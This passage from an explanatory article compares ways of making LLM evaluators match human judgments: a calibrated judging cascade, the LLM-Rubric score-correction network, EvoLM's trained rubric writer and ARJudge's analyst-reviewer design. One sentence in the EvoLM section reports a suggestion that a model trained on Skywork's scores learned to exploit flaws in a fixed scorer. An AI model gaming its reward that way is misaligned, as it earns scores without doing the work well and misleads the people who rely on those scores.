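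Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, using 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of the splits and judged 55.7% of the pairs. With its threshold set from the observed rate and no safety margin, GPT-4 judged slightly more pairs (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. On chatbot answers, with a target of 80%, the cascade judged 77.6% of the pairs at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time.

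However, the confidence score can be expensive to compute. Jung and colleagues prompted each model up to five times, with a different set of human-labelled examples each time, and averaged the probabilities. With a target of 85% on the chatbot answers, going from one prompt to five raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%, while the cost rose from 0.66 to 2.85 times the cost of one GPT-4 verdict per pair.

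The guarantee requires the calibration set to be a random sample of the kind of text the system will judge. Jung and colleagues tried a mild violation of this, keeping the task the same but calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in at least 90.7% of runs. But an insurer that calibrated on letters about car claims would have no guarantee for letters about health claims.

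The guarantee also applies only to the average over all accepted verdicts. An evaluator could meet a 90% target overall and still do much worse on one type of letter, or be wrong about the one letter a customer disputes.

This method removes the guesswork from choosing a threshold and lets the cascade decline to judge some texts. Someone still has to judge those, which at the 90% target were 44% of the summary pairs. Each may need more than one person, because on the chatbot answers, people agreed with one another less on the pairs the system declined (0.815) than on those it judged (0.902).

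### A small network that corrects the scores

A prompted evaluator may recognise the relevant faults but weigh them differently from the human judges it is meant to match. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) leaves the evaluator unchanged and trains a small neural network to predict human scores from its answers.

In their experiment, GPT-3.5 read conversations between users and an assistant for IT problems. It answered nine multiple-choice questions in separate calls. Eight were about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, and one was about the user's overall satisfaction, from 1 to 4. The network takes the probabilities of all the answers, $x$, and passes them through two hidden layers to predict the score that a particular rater, $a$, would give:

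$$z_1 = \sigma((W_1 + W_1^a)x), \quad z_2 = \sigma((W_2 + W_2^a)z_1), \quad p = \text{softmax}((V + V^a)z_2)$$

The formula leaves out constant terms. All raters share the weights $W_1$, $W_2$ and $V$, while the weights marked $a$ adjust for one rater's habits, such as seldom giving a 4. The final score is the probability-weighted average, as in G-Eval. A network like this can learn rules that a weighted total can't express. For an insurer, it could learn that a courteous tone adds nothing to a refusal letter's score if the letter doesn't cite the policy clause.

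Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings of simulated conversations and tested it on 223 real ones. The error in the table is root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's satisfaction score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same answer, corrected by a network | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine answers, combined by a network | 0.422 | 0.350 |

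GPT-3.5's own scores were less accurate than giving every conversation the average training score, which would have produced an error of 0.82. Correcting GPT-3.5's scores helped a little, but adding the other eight answers helped more.

The error and correlation in the last row are hard to reconcile. Cutting the error from 0.82 to 0.422 should require a correlation of at least about 0.86 if both measures cover the same ratings in the same way. The mismatch might arise because the correlation was calculated separately for each rater. Until someone settles this, the correlation of 0.350 is the safer guide to how well the method ranks conversations.

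Part of the gain also depends on knowing which rater's score to predict. Without the rater-specific weights, the error rose to 0.601 and the correlation fell to 0.198. This matters to an insurer that wants one standard for every letter, because it would not be predicting a particular rater's score.

The network can correct consistent harshness and badly chosen weights with far fewer labels than most tuned evaluators need, but it can't recover information that the evaluator missed. When Hashemi and colleagues also gave it the human raters' answers to the eight detailed questions, the correlation rose to 0.717, so the main limitation seems to have been GPT-3.5's answers. A new criterion or a new version of the underlying model would probably require fresh labels. All the conversations were about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, so the experiment didn't test whether the corrections work on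 other subjects.

### Training the model that writes the criteria

Another option is to train the model that writes the evaluator's rubric, rather than the evaluator itself or a correction to its scores. In *EvoLM* (2026), Li, Xin and colleagues start from the idea that a useful rubric should help an evaluator tell a better response from a worse one.

For each request, a rubric writer based on Qwen3-8B produces several candidate rubrics. A smaller evaluator, Qwen3-1.7B, uses each rubric to score two responses from 0 to 1, and its weights never change. If the presumed better response gets $s^+$ and the other gets $s^-$, the rubric's reward is

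$$R = 0.7(s^+ - s^-) + 0.3f$$

where $f$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. A well-formed rubric that leads to scores of 0.8 and 0.3 earns 0.65, while one that leads to equal scores earns only 0.3. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-rewarded kinds of rubric more likely.

This method needs no human labels. The same Qwen3-8B model also learns to answer the requests, and one way of building the pairs assumes that its recent answers are better than its earlier ones. That is reasonable on average, but some recent answers will be worse.

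Training made the rubrics more concrete. For a question about the largest area that a perimeter of 48 can enclose, the trained rubric included the expected answer, 144. The evaluator only had to look for that number, which is much easier than checking a proof. Li and colleagues also tested the rubrics with evaluators that were not used in the training.

| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench 2, untrained writer | RewardBench 2, trained writer | JudgeBench, untrained writer | JudgeBench, trained writer |
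|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 62.4 | 46.6 | 62.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 40.5 | 43.9 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.1 | 28.7 | 24.6 | 35.7 |

A better rubric doesn't seem to help much if the evaluator can't apply it. The trained rubrics raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 22.7 points but didn't help Mistral 7B there. Most of that benchmark involves picking the best of four responses, so random guessing would get about 25%, and Mistral was close to that with either set of rubrics. On JudgeBench, Mistral gained 11 points but remained below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. So many of the JudgeBench figures may be below 50% because evaluators sometimes give both responses the same score, which can't identify a winner.

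Directly tuned evaluators can be far more accurate. Skywork, a model trained to give each response a single score without a rubric, reached 86.4% on RewardBench 2. However, it did worse as a source of rewards for training other models. A model trained with EvoLM's rubrics averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, while one trained with Skywork's scores averaged 59.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that the Skywork-trained model learned to exploit flaws in a fixed scorer.

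EvoLM's approach replaces vague criteria with specific ones that a person can read and correct. The evaluator still has its limits, and the rubric writer can introduce new errors. For example, if the rubric gives the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, the evaluator may penalise every correct solution.

### A tuned analyst with an untuned reviewer

*Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ARJudge, which uses two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to choose the better of two responses. The first copy, the analyst, was trained on about 25,000 examples. It writes questions suited to the request and compares the responses on each. If a question concerns something countable, such as a word limit, the analyst writes a short Python program and uses the result. The second copy, which has no special training, reviews the analysis against the original request and gives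 the verdict.

To measure the effect of the review, Xu and colleagues also had the second copy give its verdict straight from the analysis.

| Accuracy (%) | Untuned Qwen alone | Tuned analysis, no review | Tuned analysis, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's test | 80.0 | 81.7 | 81.0 |
| PandaLM's test | 80.7 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Auto-J's test | 73.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| MT-Bench | 75.2 | 79.1 | 78.3 |
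| LLMBar, adversarial sets | 52.6 | 63.7 | 68.2 |

The tuned analysis helped on every test, but the review helped only on LLMBar, where wrong answers look better than correct ones. There, the review corrected 7.8% of the verdicts and made 3.6% wrong that had been right. On Auto-J's test, it corrected 2.3% and made 3.4% wrong. The untuned model was most useful on the material least like the tuned model's training data, so a developer might save money by reviewing only unusual requests.

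ARJudge reduces the tuned evaluator's preference for polished wrong answers, and its programs can count words more reliably than a language model. It still trailed GPT-4o on LLMBar (79.8%), and only 72.9% of its verdicts there stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. It also writes questions, several analyses and a review for each pair, which offsets some of the savings from using a small model. Since the analyst and the reviewer began as the same model, they probably miss some of the same errors. A reviewer from a different model family might catch more of the analyst's errors.
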